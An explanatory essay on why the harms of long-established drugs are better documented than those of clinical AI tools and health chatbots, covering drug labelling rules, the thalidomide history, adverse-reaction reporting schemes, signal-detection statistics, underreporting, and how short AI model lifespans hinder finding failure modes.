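# Why the harms of established treatments are better known than those of clinical AI tools

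## How a treatment's harms become known

Most medical treatments harm some of the people who receive them. For drugs, devices and procedures in long use, clinicians and regulators have recorded many of these harms, which patients are most at risk, and the signs to watch for. Artificial intelligence (AI) tools entered clinical care recently, and for most of them nobody has compiled a comparable record. This does not make AI tools more dangerous, because a drug with many known harms may injure far more people than a tool whose harms have not been recorded.

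A doctor who prescribes an older drug in the United States can look up its harms on the label, the prescribing information that the manufacturer must supply. *§ 201.80 Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the rules for older drugs. Under "Contraindications", the manufacturer must describe the situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Under "Precautions", it must name the drugs that interact with this one and briefly explain how. It must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard, even if nobody has yet proved that the drug is the cause. The standard for contraindications is higher, since only "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities" qualify. If a drug has none, the label says "None known." Another regulation, *§ 201.56 Requirements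 on content and format of labeling*, requires the manufacturer to update the label when new information makes it inaccurate.

Users of a new AI tool often have no equivalent of the leaflet in a box of medicine. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from the European CAIDX network, describes clinicians who lack relevant information from manufacturers, and suggests a mandatory document modelled on that leaflet. The closest existing document is the model card, a short account of a model's tested performance and limits, but it is not yet widely used. AI software that has passed a regulator's review comes with labelling, and *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, tells users to read it for the tool's approved use and potential limitations. But a label can list only the harms that someone has found, and few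 people have had the chance to find the harms of a new tool.

### What counts as a failure mode

A failure mode is a specific, repeatable way in which a treatment or tool causes harm, together with the conditions that bring it on. Knowing these conditions helps clinicians prevent the harm. A prescriber can do little with the warning "this drug can cause bleeding", but can use "this drug causes bleeding in people who also take a blood thinner" to identify which patients to protect. The warning "the model sometimes makes things up" is similarly unhelpful because it does not specify when this happens.

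Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*. A hospital uses a large language model (an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) for three tasks: summarising hospital stays, drafting consultation notes and writing discharge instructions. Staff flag missing information in each, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When the hospital groups the three sets of complaints, it finds that the omissions occur once the input exceeds a certain length. It can then address the problem by shortening the input before the model receives it.

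Clinicians cannot easily predict such failures from their experience with colleagues. The radiology syllabus refers to "distinctly non-human failure modes", and a doctor who knows the mistakes a tired junior colleague makes has little reason to expect a tool to fail at a particular input length. Device rules may not fill this gap. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, a review of the European Union's device regulation, finds that general risk-management requirements may not fully cover problems such as algorithmic bias and performance that drifts over time.

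An established intervention is a drug, device, procedure or talking therapy that has been in routine use for many years in a largely stable form. A hip implant redesigned every year would not qualify, even if the brand were old. A clinical AI tool is any AI system that influences a person's care. This definition needs to be broad to cover both software that marks a suspected bleed on a brain scan and a chatbot that someone asks whether their chest pain is urgent.

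### Authorised devices and general chatbots

Those two examples are regulated very differently. An authorised AI device is software that a regulator has allowed onto the market for a stated medical purpose. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. None used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which composes new text or images in response to a user's input.

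An authorised device usually changes only after review, but its maker can agree a change control plan with the regulator in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has reviewed the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each.

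The maker of a general chatbot such as ChatGPT needs no such permission and can change the product at will. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarises the parts of a generative tool that may change over time, including the underlying model, its standing instructions, how it retrieves information and its guardrails. A model version is one fixed state of all these parts, and it may not last long. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* recorded a change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the same model's response style on 10 February, and three days later it retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT.

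OpenAI announced those changes, but a vendor can also update a model silently, without telling users. Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospitals may not always know when a vendor has altered a language model. Even an announcement may be of little use to a clinician. In the January entry, OpenAI promises a more conversational tone, but nobody could tell from that whether the chatbot's answers about chest pain had also changed.

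In practice, the boundary between the two regimes is blurred. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* says that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions, but describes the health feature as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Eligible US users have been able to connect their medical records to it since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Commercial chatbots remain outside the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported, and many firms that build generative tools for hospitals keep to administrative functions that do not trigger device rules. Drafting a clinic note is nominally administrative, but the next doctor still reads the note and acts on it.

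In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it accepts may bring risks that earlier AI devices did not. But the paper does not settle which generative functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, and formal policy could be months or years away. In November, Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds of comments. One idea in the FDA's paper comes close to a drug label's list of harms. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products, could voluntarily file information with the FDA, including known limitations and failure modes. But the file would be confidential. Hall Render notes that a device maker could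 cite it without reading it, and the clinician using the device would presumably not see it either.

### Five steps from a harm to a change in practice

Five things must happen before a harm to one patient helps protect the next. The harm occurs, someone notices it, someone identifies its cause, someone pools it with similar cases, and the findings change practice. Two invented cases show where this process can stop.

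In the drug case, a 78-year-old woman has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years. Her doctor adds an antifungal for a nail infection. The antifungal slows the breakdown of the blood-pressure drug, so the drug builds up in her blood, and her sodium falls over three weeks. She becomes confused and breaks her wrist on the stairs.

In the chatbot case, a 60-year-old man takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clots but makes bleeding more likely. He mentions this at the start of a long conversation with a chatbot about diet and sleep. Forty messages later, he asks what to take for a sore back. The chatbot no longer accounts for the warfarin and suggests ibuprofen, which is dangerous to combine with it. A week later, he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

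Both harms have now occurred, and quite possibly nobody will recognise either as the harm of a treatment or tool. The woman's family put her confusion down to age, and the emergency doctor sets her wrist. According to Rawson (2016), in *Drug safety*, how soon a first report appears depends partly on physicians' astuteness in recognising a drug reaction. Her short latency, the time between exposure and harm, helps. It was only three weeks, and after three years hardly anyone would think of the nail infection. The man's bleeding is impossible to miss, but his doctors can already explain it, because he took warfarin and ibuprofen, a well-known bad combination. That explanation is complete as pharmacology, so no one has a reason to ask who suggested the ibuprofen.

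If the woman's doctor becomes suspicious and measures her sodium, a low result could have several causes, since illness can lower it too. The doctor can test for the antifungal's effect fairly well by stopping the drug and seeing whether her sodium recovers. The obvious equivalent for the chatbot is to ask the question again, but the answer may mean very little. A chatbot can respond differently to the same words, the length of the original conversation was part of the cause, and the maker may have changed the model since. Without a saved transcript and a record of the model version, the man has only his recollection as evidence.

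Attribution also means separating the tool's share of an error from the user's. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a device that expresses a patient's diabetes risk in log odds, a statistical scale that most people struggle to convert into a probability. A clinician misreads the number and gets the diagnosis wrong, but there is no malfunction to report because the software worked as designed. Conversely, technicians' errors are sometimes recorded as failures of the algorithm.

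de Kok, in *Iatrogenic to AI-trogenic Harm*, takes this further and argues that AI harm is different in kind. Ordinary medical harm, on this view, often maps onto one act by one accountable person, while harm from AI grows out of data, code and institutional habits, and responsibility disperses among them. The contrast seems too clean. The woman's fall has a prescriber, a pharmacist and two manufacturers behind it, and perhaps none of them did anything wrong. What her doctor does have is a named substance at a known dose, and the man's doctor has no equivalent.

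A single case is rarely conclusive, so cases need to be pooled. The woman's doctor may take the trouble to send the regulator or the manufacturer a spontaneous report, an unprompted account of a suspected harm. The report names both drugs, so anyone who searches the database for that pair will find the other reported cases. A cluster of cases is a signal, a pattern that suggests a new harm and calls for investigation. To calculate a rate of harm, investigators also need a denominator, the number of people who took the two drugs together, which they can estimate from prescription records.

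It is not obvious where the man's case should be reported. His hospital might report a reaction to ibuprofen, or he might complain to the chatbot's maker, but quite likely neither happens. Meanwhile, other people have been harmed by a different combination of medicine and painkiller, perhaps after using an app with another brand name that runs on the same foundation model. These cases share one failure mode, but on paper they look like unrelated accidents. The few complaints in Kellogg and colleagues' example at least arose inside a single hospital, where someone could compare them.

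Acting on a harm found in pooled reports is a separate step, and for drugs it can be slow. The manufacturer adds the interaction to the label, pharmacy software starts to display an alert, and doctors choose another antifungal or dismiss the alert. Regulators may also draw different conclusions from the same harm. Rawson gives the example of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which left the market in Europe and New Zealand but stayed on sale, under tight restrictions, in Australia, Canada and the United States. A chatbot's maker has an advantage at this step because it can change the system for every user overnight, without waiting for doctors to read a warning. But it may correct only the example someone complained about. And because general chatbots fall outside device regulation, their makers, unlike drug manufacturers, have no duty to put the failure on a label where other companies could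 learn from it.

### Use, time and institutions

Three factors, which people often confuse, could explain why the harms of an old treatment are better known. The first is how many patients have received it. With more patients, there are more unusual patients among them and more chances for a rare harm to appear. The second is time, because some harms take years to develop no matter how many people are exposed, and clinicians need time to compare what they have seen. The third is the institutions that medicine has built in order to learn: reporting schemes, registries that follow patients, courts that examine errors, professional bodies that write guidance, and rules that force a label to change.

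Wide use and systematic recording of harms do not always occur together. A herbal remedy may have been used heavily for centuries with almost no institution counting its harms, so the rarer ones go unrecorded. An authorised AI device has a regulator from its first day on the market but may run in only a handful of hospitals. General chatbots have come into enormous use very quickly, and hardly any institution is set up to learn from it. Lack of use is clearly not the obstacle for a product that 230 million people consult about their health each week. It seems doubtful that knowledge of its harms will come simply with age, as is often said of AI tools, because time alone will not create a place to report them.

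All three also depend on the treatment or tool staying the same. Experience accumulates only if the ten-thousandth patient gets what the first one got. A harm that takes five years to appear was caused by the version people were using five years earlier, and a chatbot's maker may have retired that version long before the first case appears. Institutions need a stable name to file reports under, but "ChatGPT" may refer to one model in a January report and another in a March report. Tablets mostly avoid these problems because a given drug at a given dose is the same chemical as it was twenty years ago. Stability is still a matter of degree. Doctors start giving an old drug to new kinds of patients, surgeons adjust their technique, and a model update may leave a particular failure mode unchanged.

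Medicine may not understand its older treatments well. "None known" on a label may only mean that nobody has looked. Procedures and talking therapies have no such label, and a practice that a whole profession takes for granted can go on harming patients for a long time.

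## How much use it takes to detect a harm

A drug's label may list no rare harms because too few people have taken the drug for one to appear. If a treatment harms each patient with probability p, each patient escapes harm with probability 1 − p. If patients' outcomes are independent, n patients all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one case among them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

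If a harm affects 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including even one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes 30,000 people.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a harm when a trial finds no cases. Setting the chance of seeing no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If n people take a treatment and none has a particular harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug with no cases, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 injuries if a million people then took it.

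The bound is much weaker for particular kinds of patient. In trials of the invented woman's blood-pressure tablet, perhaps only 30 of the 3,000 participants took the antifungal that interacted with it. If none of them came to harm, the combination could still harm 1 person in 10. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, points out that trial participants also tend to resemble one another and that many trials are short. Some trials begin with a run-in period, when people who tolerate the treatment badly can drop out before the trial proper.

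### Distinctive harms and common ones

One case is enough to detect a harm only if someone can tell what caused it. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) uses the term "between-the-eyes" for reactions whose cause is in little doubt. In its examples, one patient died within minutes of an injection of an imaging agent, and another died immediately after an injection of bismuth tartrate.

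A small increase in heart attacks is hard to detect because people have heart attacks anyway. Suppose that 1% of a drug's patients would have one each year without the drug, and that the drug causes one more per 10,000 patients. If researchers follow for a year 30,000 people who take the drug and 30,000 similar people who do not, they should expect 303 heart attacks in the first group and 300 in the second. Chance alone commonly moves a count of 300 up or down by about 17, so researchers could not attribute a difference of three to the drug.

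By a standard approximation, a study needs about 16b/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small increase in a common harm at the usual 5% significance level, where b is the background rate and d is the extra risk. In this example, that is 16 million people per group, compared with 30,000 people in total for a harm that the drug causes just as often but that never occurs without it. The gap widens as the extra risk shrinks, because halving the extra risk doubles the number of people needed to detect the distinctive harm and quadruples the number needed for the common one.

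A common harm may injure many people even when it is hard to detect. A drug that raised the yearly rate of heart attacks from 1% to 1.1% would cause 1,000 extra heart attacks each year among a million users, but detecting the increase would take about 160,000 people in each group.

Two drugs on Lexchin's list of Canadian withdrawals fit this pattern. Remoxipride, an antipsychotic, was withdrawn 231 days after approval because of aplastic anaemia, a rare failure of the bone marrow. Rofecoxib, a painkiller, was withdrawn after 1,802 days because of cardiovascular events, although it had been Canada's tenth most prescribed drug the year before. Two drugs are not enough to prove it, and the list also has exceptions. The antibiotic grepafloxacin was withdrawn after 565 days, also for cardiovascular events, and the antidepressant nefazodone after 3,501 days for liver damage.

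### From numbers of people to months

For a tool that changes every few months, the number of uses matters less than how long they take to produce a signal. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, gives a rough answer:

time to signal = latency + k / (N × p × r)

Here N is the number of uses per month, p is the chance of harm per use, r is the share of harms that someone both notices and reports, and k is the number of reports an investigator needs to see a pattern.

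Suppose a tool has 1 million uses a month and 1 use in 100,000 harms someone, so that it injures ten people a month. If r, the share of injuries that someone recognises and reports, is 5%, there is one report every two months, and the third arrives after six months, plus latency. If r rises to 50% for the same tool and users, there are five reports a month, and the third arrives after about 18 days, plus latency.

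Now suppose that the maker replaces this version after four months. By then it has harmed 40 people, which produces two reports on average at the lower reporting rate. A third report will probably never come, because nobody uses the version any more, and the chance of three or more is only about one in three. At the higher rate, the 40 harms produce about 20 reports, and the signal comes more than three months before the replacement, unless latency delays it. Reports about the old version may still be useful if the failure mode survives the update.

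The model's assumptions make harms easier to detect. It assumes there are no background cases, so it suits only distinctive harms, and it assumes every report goes to the same place under the same product name. If reports of one failure mode were split evenly among five places that didn't share them, each place would wait on average five times as long for its third report.

Four months is a realistic lifespan for a model version in some settings but too short in others. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed versions on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to AI models. Leading versions typically lost half their share of revenue within 12 weeks and three-quarters within 20. Because the market was growing fast, a version's actual use can fall less than its share, and versions stayed available for a median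 of 16 months. Zhang and colleagues expect companies that have tested a version in their own systems to switch more slowly, and this probably applies to many hospital suppliers. Companies usually change a consumer chatbot's default model as soon as a new one comes out.

This can happen quickly with ChatGPT. OpenAI announced a new default model on 5 May (*GPT‑5.5 Instant*, 2026). Three months later, free users moved to GPT-5.6 Luna, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：面向免费用户 将默认模型升级为GPT-5.6 LUNA* (2026). By late November, OpenAI had set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 and was rolling out GPT-6.2, according to Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). In the six-month example, the third report would have arrived after the May default had gone.

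### Measured delays for drugs

For drugs that eventually left the market, the real delays were much longer than six months. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected harm. It excludes herbal and non-prescription products. The researchers searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, medical databases and textbooks. For each drug, they recorded the year of its launch, of the first published report of the harm, and of its first withdrawal in any country.

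The table gives the median delays in years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in brackets. The medians do not add up because each was calculated separately.

| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

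First reports of harm came sooner for newer drugs. Better surveillance probably explains much of this, but some of the improvement is likely to be an artefact of which drugs the review could include. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, whereas one launched in 1950 had more than sixty. Even among drugs launched after 1960, 31% were on sale for at least five years before the first report.

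Onakpoya and colleagues found that when the first report of a harm came quickly, the withdrawal did not follow it any sooner. They suggest that regulators struggled to establish cause and acted inconsistently on the reports they had. Delays were shorter from 1985 onwards, when more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole review. But the time-to-signal model covers only the time until the signal, and for half of the 462 drugs in the review, at least six more years passed before any country withdrew them.

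The review also does not cover the time between the first injury and the first report. Onakpoya and colleagues doubt that this gap much affected their results. That seems optimistic for a harm like the woman's confusion, which her family attributed to age, because such injuries could continue for years before anyone published a case.

The most extreme delays appear in Onakpoya and colleagues' 2015 study of 95 drugs withdrawn after deaths. People were using ethyl nitrite by 1850, but the first report of a death, an infant's, appeared in 1977, 127 years later. The first reported death from phenobarbital, a sedative, dates from 1929, but no country withdrew the drug until Sweden did in 1985. For 38 of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, the first withdrawal in any country came more than two years after the first reported death.

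Doctors may know about a harm long before the drug is withdrawn. When the deaths were due to overdose, withdrawal took an average of 13 years from the first reported death, compared with 4 years when people died at normal doses. Doctors may have known that an overdose could kill but judged the drug worth keeping.

Withdrawal is also the last resort, and a warning can come much earlier. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) studied 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, which let patients have them before trials had confirmed that they helped patients live longer or better. By April 2025, the FDA had since taken safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons.

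The FDA had required follow-up studies with safety analyses for 13 of the drugs, and 12 of those had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Looking for harm may have helped to find it, but the agency may also have asked for these analyses where it already had concerns. Two years is quick by the standards of drug safety, but ChatGPT could go through several default models in that time.

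### Chatbots with tens of millions of daily health users

More than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about healthcare in January 2026, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). By July, OpenAI reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking it health questions. ChatGPT's weekly users also grew from 800 million in the January report to 1.2 billion in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so 40 million a day may now be too low.

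If each person's daily visit counts as one use, 40 million a day gives an N of 1.2 billion a month. With the other numbers from the earlier example unchanged, a harm that affects 1 use in 100,000 would injure 12,000 people a month, and with r at 5% the third report would arrive in under four hours, plus latency. It would take four months if people reported only about 1 injury in 16,000, which is conceivable for a product with no obvious place to report to.

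N is much smaller for a failure that occurs only under narrow conditions. Perhaps one daily visit in a million involves warfarin and a question about painkillers late in a long conversation, as in the invented chatbot case. That would be 1,200 such visits a month. If 1 in 100 of these led to a serious bleed, 12 people a month would be harmed, and at a 5% reporting rate the third report would take five months. Total use of ChatGPT is therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone would find this problem.

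OpenAI can examine conversations without waiting for anyone to report an injury. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes automated monitors that look for possible factual errors in health answers, across billions of messages a week. In two months, the share of answers with at least one flagged error fell by 71%. Few drug regulators could measure a change so quickly. But the monitors count factual errors, and an answer can be harmful without containing one. Ibuprofen can relieve a sore back, so a check for factual errors might well pass the answer that recommended it to the man on warfarin and put him in hospital.

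Attribution is harder still, because bad advice often leads to an ordinary illness. *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) mentions two reported cases. One patient developed bromism, an unusual form of poisoning, after following instructions from ChatGPT. A doctor who diagnoses bromism has good reason to ask what the patient has been taking, and why. The other patient had a transplanted kidney, stopped taking antibiotics after a misleading AI answer, and lost the kidney. Transplanted kidneys fail for many reasons, so a doctor could easily have explained this failure without hearing about the AI.

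A chatbot can affect the care of a patient who has never used it. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026, people in the United States sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's healthcare (EconoTimes, *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, 2026). If a daughter asks ChatGPT about her father's tablets and then changes his dose, he could truthfully say no if his doctor asks whether he has used AI.

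To detect harms that look like ordinary illness, investigators would need to compare large groups of people. ChatGPT has enough users for even the 16 million per group in the heart attack example. But the conversations are on OpenAI's servers and the heart attacks are in hospital records, so someone would have to link the two. Users may also differ from non-users in ways that distort the comparison. People often ask about chest pain because they have it, so they would probably have more heart attacks than other people even if every answer were perfect.

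Some harms take time to appear, and neither more users nor better reporting can shorten that delay. If a chatbot tells someone that a changing mole is harmless, it may be a year or more before a doctor finds the melanoma. If that person had asked ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, free users would have moved to another model by August, but the diagnosis might not come until the summer of 2027.

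## Case reports and side-effect reporting for drugs and devices

Clinicians have usually been the ones to notice a drug's harms, when they see something odd, suspect a treatment and report it to a medical journal or a national reporting scheme. The first national schemes were set up in the years after the discovery of the harms of thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea.

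### Thalidomide

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in November 1957 as a non-toxic sedative, although nobody had tested it on pregnant animals, according to *The History of Thalidomide*. The Distillers Company sold it in Britain and Australia as Distaval.

On 4 May 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered a baby with severely shortened arms and a blocked bowel. His hospital had 4,000 births a year, and he had never seen such a case there in seven years as an obstetrician. He delivered a second on 24 May and a third on 8 June. NEH's *Sixty Years Ago, a Rash of Mysterious Birth Defects*, an extract from a book by Jennifer Vanderbes, reports that nurses had noticed a run of miscarriages with odd malformations, all among McBride's patients, and that the medical superintendent was secretly mapping the mothers' addresses to avoid a panic about a nuclear reactor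 south of the city. McBride went through the three women's notes and found one drug in common, Distaval, which he had prescribed himself. The hospital stopped using it within a week of the third birth.

Distillers' local sales manager thought McBride's concern preposterous, since thalidomide had been on sale in Britain for years. A professor of pharmacology declined to test the drug on animals. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, Distillers did not receive its Australian staff's report of the concern until 21 November, more than five months after McBride's hospital had acted.

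German doctors had many more cases but struggled to connect them with the drug. By August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker had details of 20 cases, and five of the mothers had mentioned thalidomide. He dismissed the connection because someone had told him, wrongly, that Americans used the drug widely and had no such births. Another paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, asked one family what the mother had taken and got a list of ten drugs that did not include thalidomide. Some women had taken it unknowingly, in mixtures not labelled as containing it. In November Lenz found two more mothers who had used it, and Weicker rechecked his files and found 34. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November.

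The manufacturers then withdrew thalidomide in Germany and Britain. Nissen and Wynn (2014), in *The clinical case report*, date the company's announcement to 2 December. McBride's famous letter appeared in *The Lancet* two weeks later, so it played no part in the decision. In the three-paragraph letter, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016), he reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug and asked whether other readers had seen the same. Most case reports give no such percentage because the writer does not know how many people took the drug. McBride could give one because he had prescribed thalidomide himself and could count the patients who took it.

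An earlier letter did help to uncover the harm. In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a short report in which Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland, described four patients with tingling, cold hands and feet after long use of thalidomide. McBride remembered it when looking for an explanation. Reports of nerve damage also made Frances Kelsey, who was assessing thalidomide for the FDA, doubt that the drug was as harmless as claimed. The resulting delay kept it off the US market until the birth defects became known.

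By the time of the withdrawals, some 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The first was born in December 1956, almost five years before the withdrawal, to the wife of a Grünenthal employee who had brought home samples. Yet this harm was easy to recognise. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* attributes its detection to the malformation being both visible and rare. If thalidomide had only caused miscarriages, which are common, three cases in five weeks would not have alarmed anyone.

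Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 so that doctors could report suspected side effects directly to a regulator, without first persuading a company or a journal. The scheme now receives about 60,000 reports in an average year, according to Cave's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated*. Patients have been able to report since 2005, and the regulator, the MHRA, says the public are now the largest contributors. There was good precedent for including them, since a mother was the first to suggest that her daughter's rare vaginal tumour might come from diethylstilboestrol, which the mother had taken during pregnancy two decades earlier.

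### How to judge a single case

A report to one of these schemes records a suspicion, and an assessor then judges how likely it is that the drug was responsible. The assessor checks whether the reaction began at a plausible interval after the patient took the drug, whether it improved when the patient stopped, whether it came back when the patient took the drug again, and whether anything else could explain it. A reaction that comes back is strong evidence that the drug caused it, but doctors rarely give the drug again on purpose if the reaction was dangerous.

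Florence's four patients met some of these tests. Their symptoms began during treatment and eased, but did not go away, when they stopped taking the drug. Two of the tests were useless for the birth defects, since stopping the drug cannot restore a limb and no doctor would repeat the exposure in another pregnancy. As late as April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, doubted that thalidomide was to blame, because some women who took it had healthy babies and some mothers of affected babies denied taking it. The drug did its damage only in a short period of early pregnancy, up to about day 50, which explained the healthy babies. The unlabelled mixtures could explain the denials. Warkany was finally convinced when the epidemic ended after the drug's withdrawal, which was in effect the stopping test applied to a whole population.

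Scoring scales make such judgements more consistent. The best known is the ten-question scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. The table applies five of its questions to the invented woman whose sodium fell after her doctor prescribed an antifungal alongside her blood-pressure tablet. In this example, her sodium recovered when she stopped the antifungal, and her doctor had ruled out other illness.

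| Question | Yes | No | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did objective evidence, such as a blood test, confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The other five questions cover earlier reports of the reaction, the response to a placebo, the level of the drug in the blood, the effect of changing the dose, and the patient's past reactions. If none of these adds points, her total is 6, which counts as "probable" (5 to 8). If an infection could also have lowered her sodium, the total drops to 3, or "possible" (1 to 4). A "definite" reaction needs at least 9. The scale was designed for single drugs and fits an interaction like hers only roughly, but it shows how much the rating can depend on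 whether the doctor looked for other causes.

Reports need these checks even when they come from someone with a good record of spotting harms. McBride later accused another pregnancy drug, Debendox, of causing birth defects, and UNSW Embryology notes that the affair ended in a case over his falsification of data. Other research has since cleared the drug.

### Screening thousands of reports

No regulator can investigate every combination of drug and reaction in a large database by hand, so software first looks for combinations that turn up more often than expected. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the same share for all other drugs:

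proportional reporting ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 98,900 | 99,000 |

In this invented database, the reaction appears in 2% of the suspected drug's reports and about 0.1% of other drugs' reports, so the ratio is about 20. If the drug were like the others, about one of its 1,000 reports would mention this reaction.

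*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives the usual thresholds for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what would be expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. The formula in *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a paper on a rare reaction to antipsychotics, gives a chi-squared value of about 282 here, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

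Weaker signals are often false. A chi-squared of 4 or more occurs by chance in nearly 5% of comparisons, so a search through 10,000 unrelated pairs could produce several hundred that pass this test. The other two thresholds remove some of these, and researchers can also use a stricter statistical test, as *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* does. *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods* describes a version of the ratio for two drugs taken together, which could detect the woman's combination if enough doctors reported it.

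Every number in the table is a count of reports, not patients, so a ratio of 20 does not mean that patients on the drug are 20 times as likely to have the reaction. The ratio would be the same whether the 20 cases came from 10,000 users or 10 million.

The ratio can also change when the drug's safety has not. Suppose a television programme about the reaction prompts doctors to report 20 old cases they had never sent in. The ratio almost doubles, to about 39. If instead the programme is about nausea, and 9,000 people report that the drug made them feel sick, the drug now has 10,000 reports. The 20 serious cases are only 0.2% of them, and the ratio falls to 1.98. This is just below the threshold, so the software would no longer flag the reaction, even though it is as common as before. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026) lists media attention and lawsuits among the factors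 that affect how many reports a product receives.

### Harms that nobody reports

Most suspected reactions never reach a database. Hazell and Shakir's systematic review, summarised in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*, covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reactions researchers detected with those reported. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

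If 94% of cases go unreported, the 20 reports in the worked example represent about 330 cases. The total would be about 110 if 82% go unreported, and 1,000 if 98% do. An investigator who does not know which rate applies therefore faces a ninefold range in the number of injuries, in addition to any uncertainty about how many people took the drug.

Even a severe reaction may go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, usually caused by drugs, is a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes over six years, only 4% of which had been reported to the national scheme. But reporting is not always this low. The same review cites an Australian hospital that had reported about 72% of its severe skin reactions.

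Mikael Hoffmann, a Swedish physician interviewed in Drug Safety Matters' *Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, disagrees with the usual explanation that doctors are too busy to report side effects. He argues that doctors care most about the patient in front of them, whom a report to a regulator does not help, and that a better way to record reactions in the patient's electronic notes would fit that motive. This seems plausible, because the next doctor to treat that patient needs to know about the reaction.

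### Clinicians who reported serious reactions

A few clinicians have suffered for publicising a harm. Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020) studied 18 clinicians who had published reports of severe harm from 15 drugs and one device. The study was part of the Southern Network on Adverse Reactions (SONAR), a US research group. Eleven of the 18 described personal or professional repercussions. Five said that company executives had threatened them, three were sued or threatened with a lawsuit, and one lost a professorship. Five asked to present their findings at FDA advisory meetings, but FDA staff turned them down.

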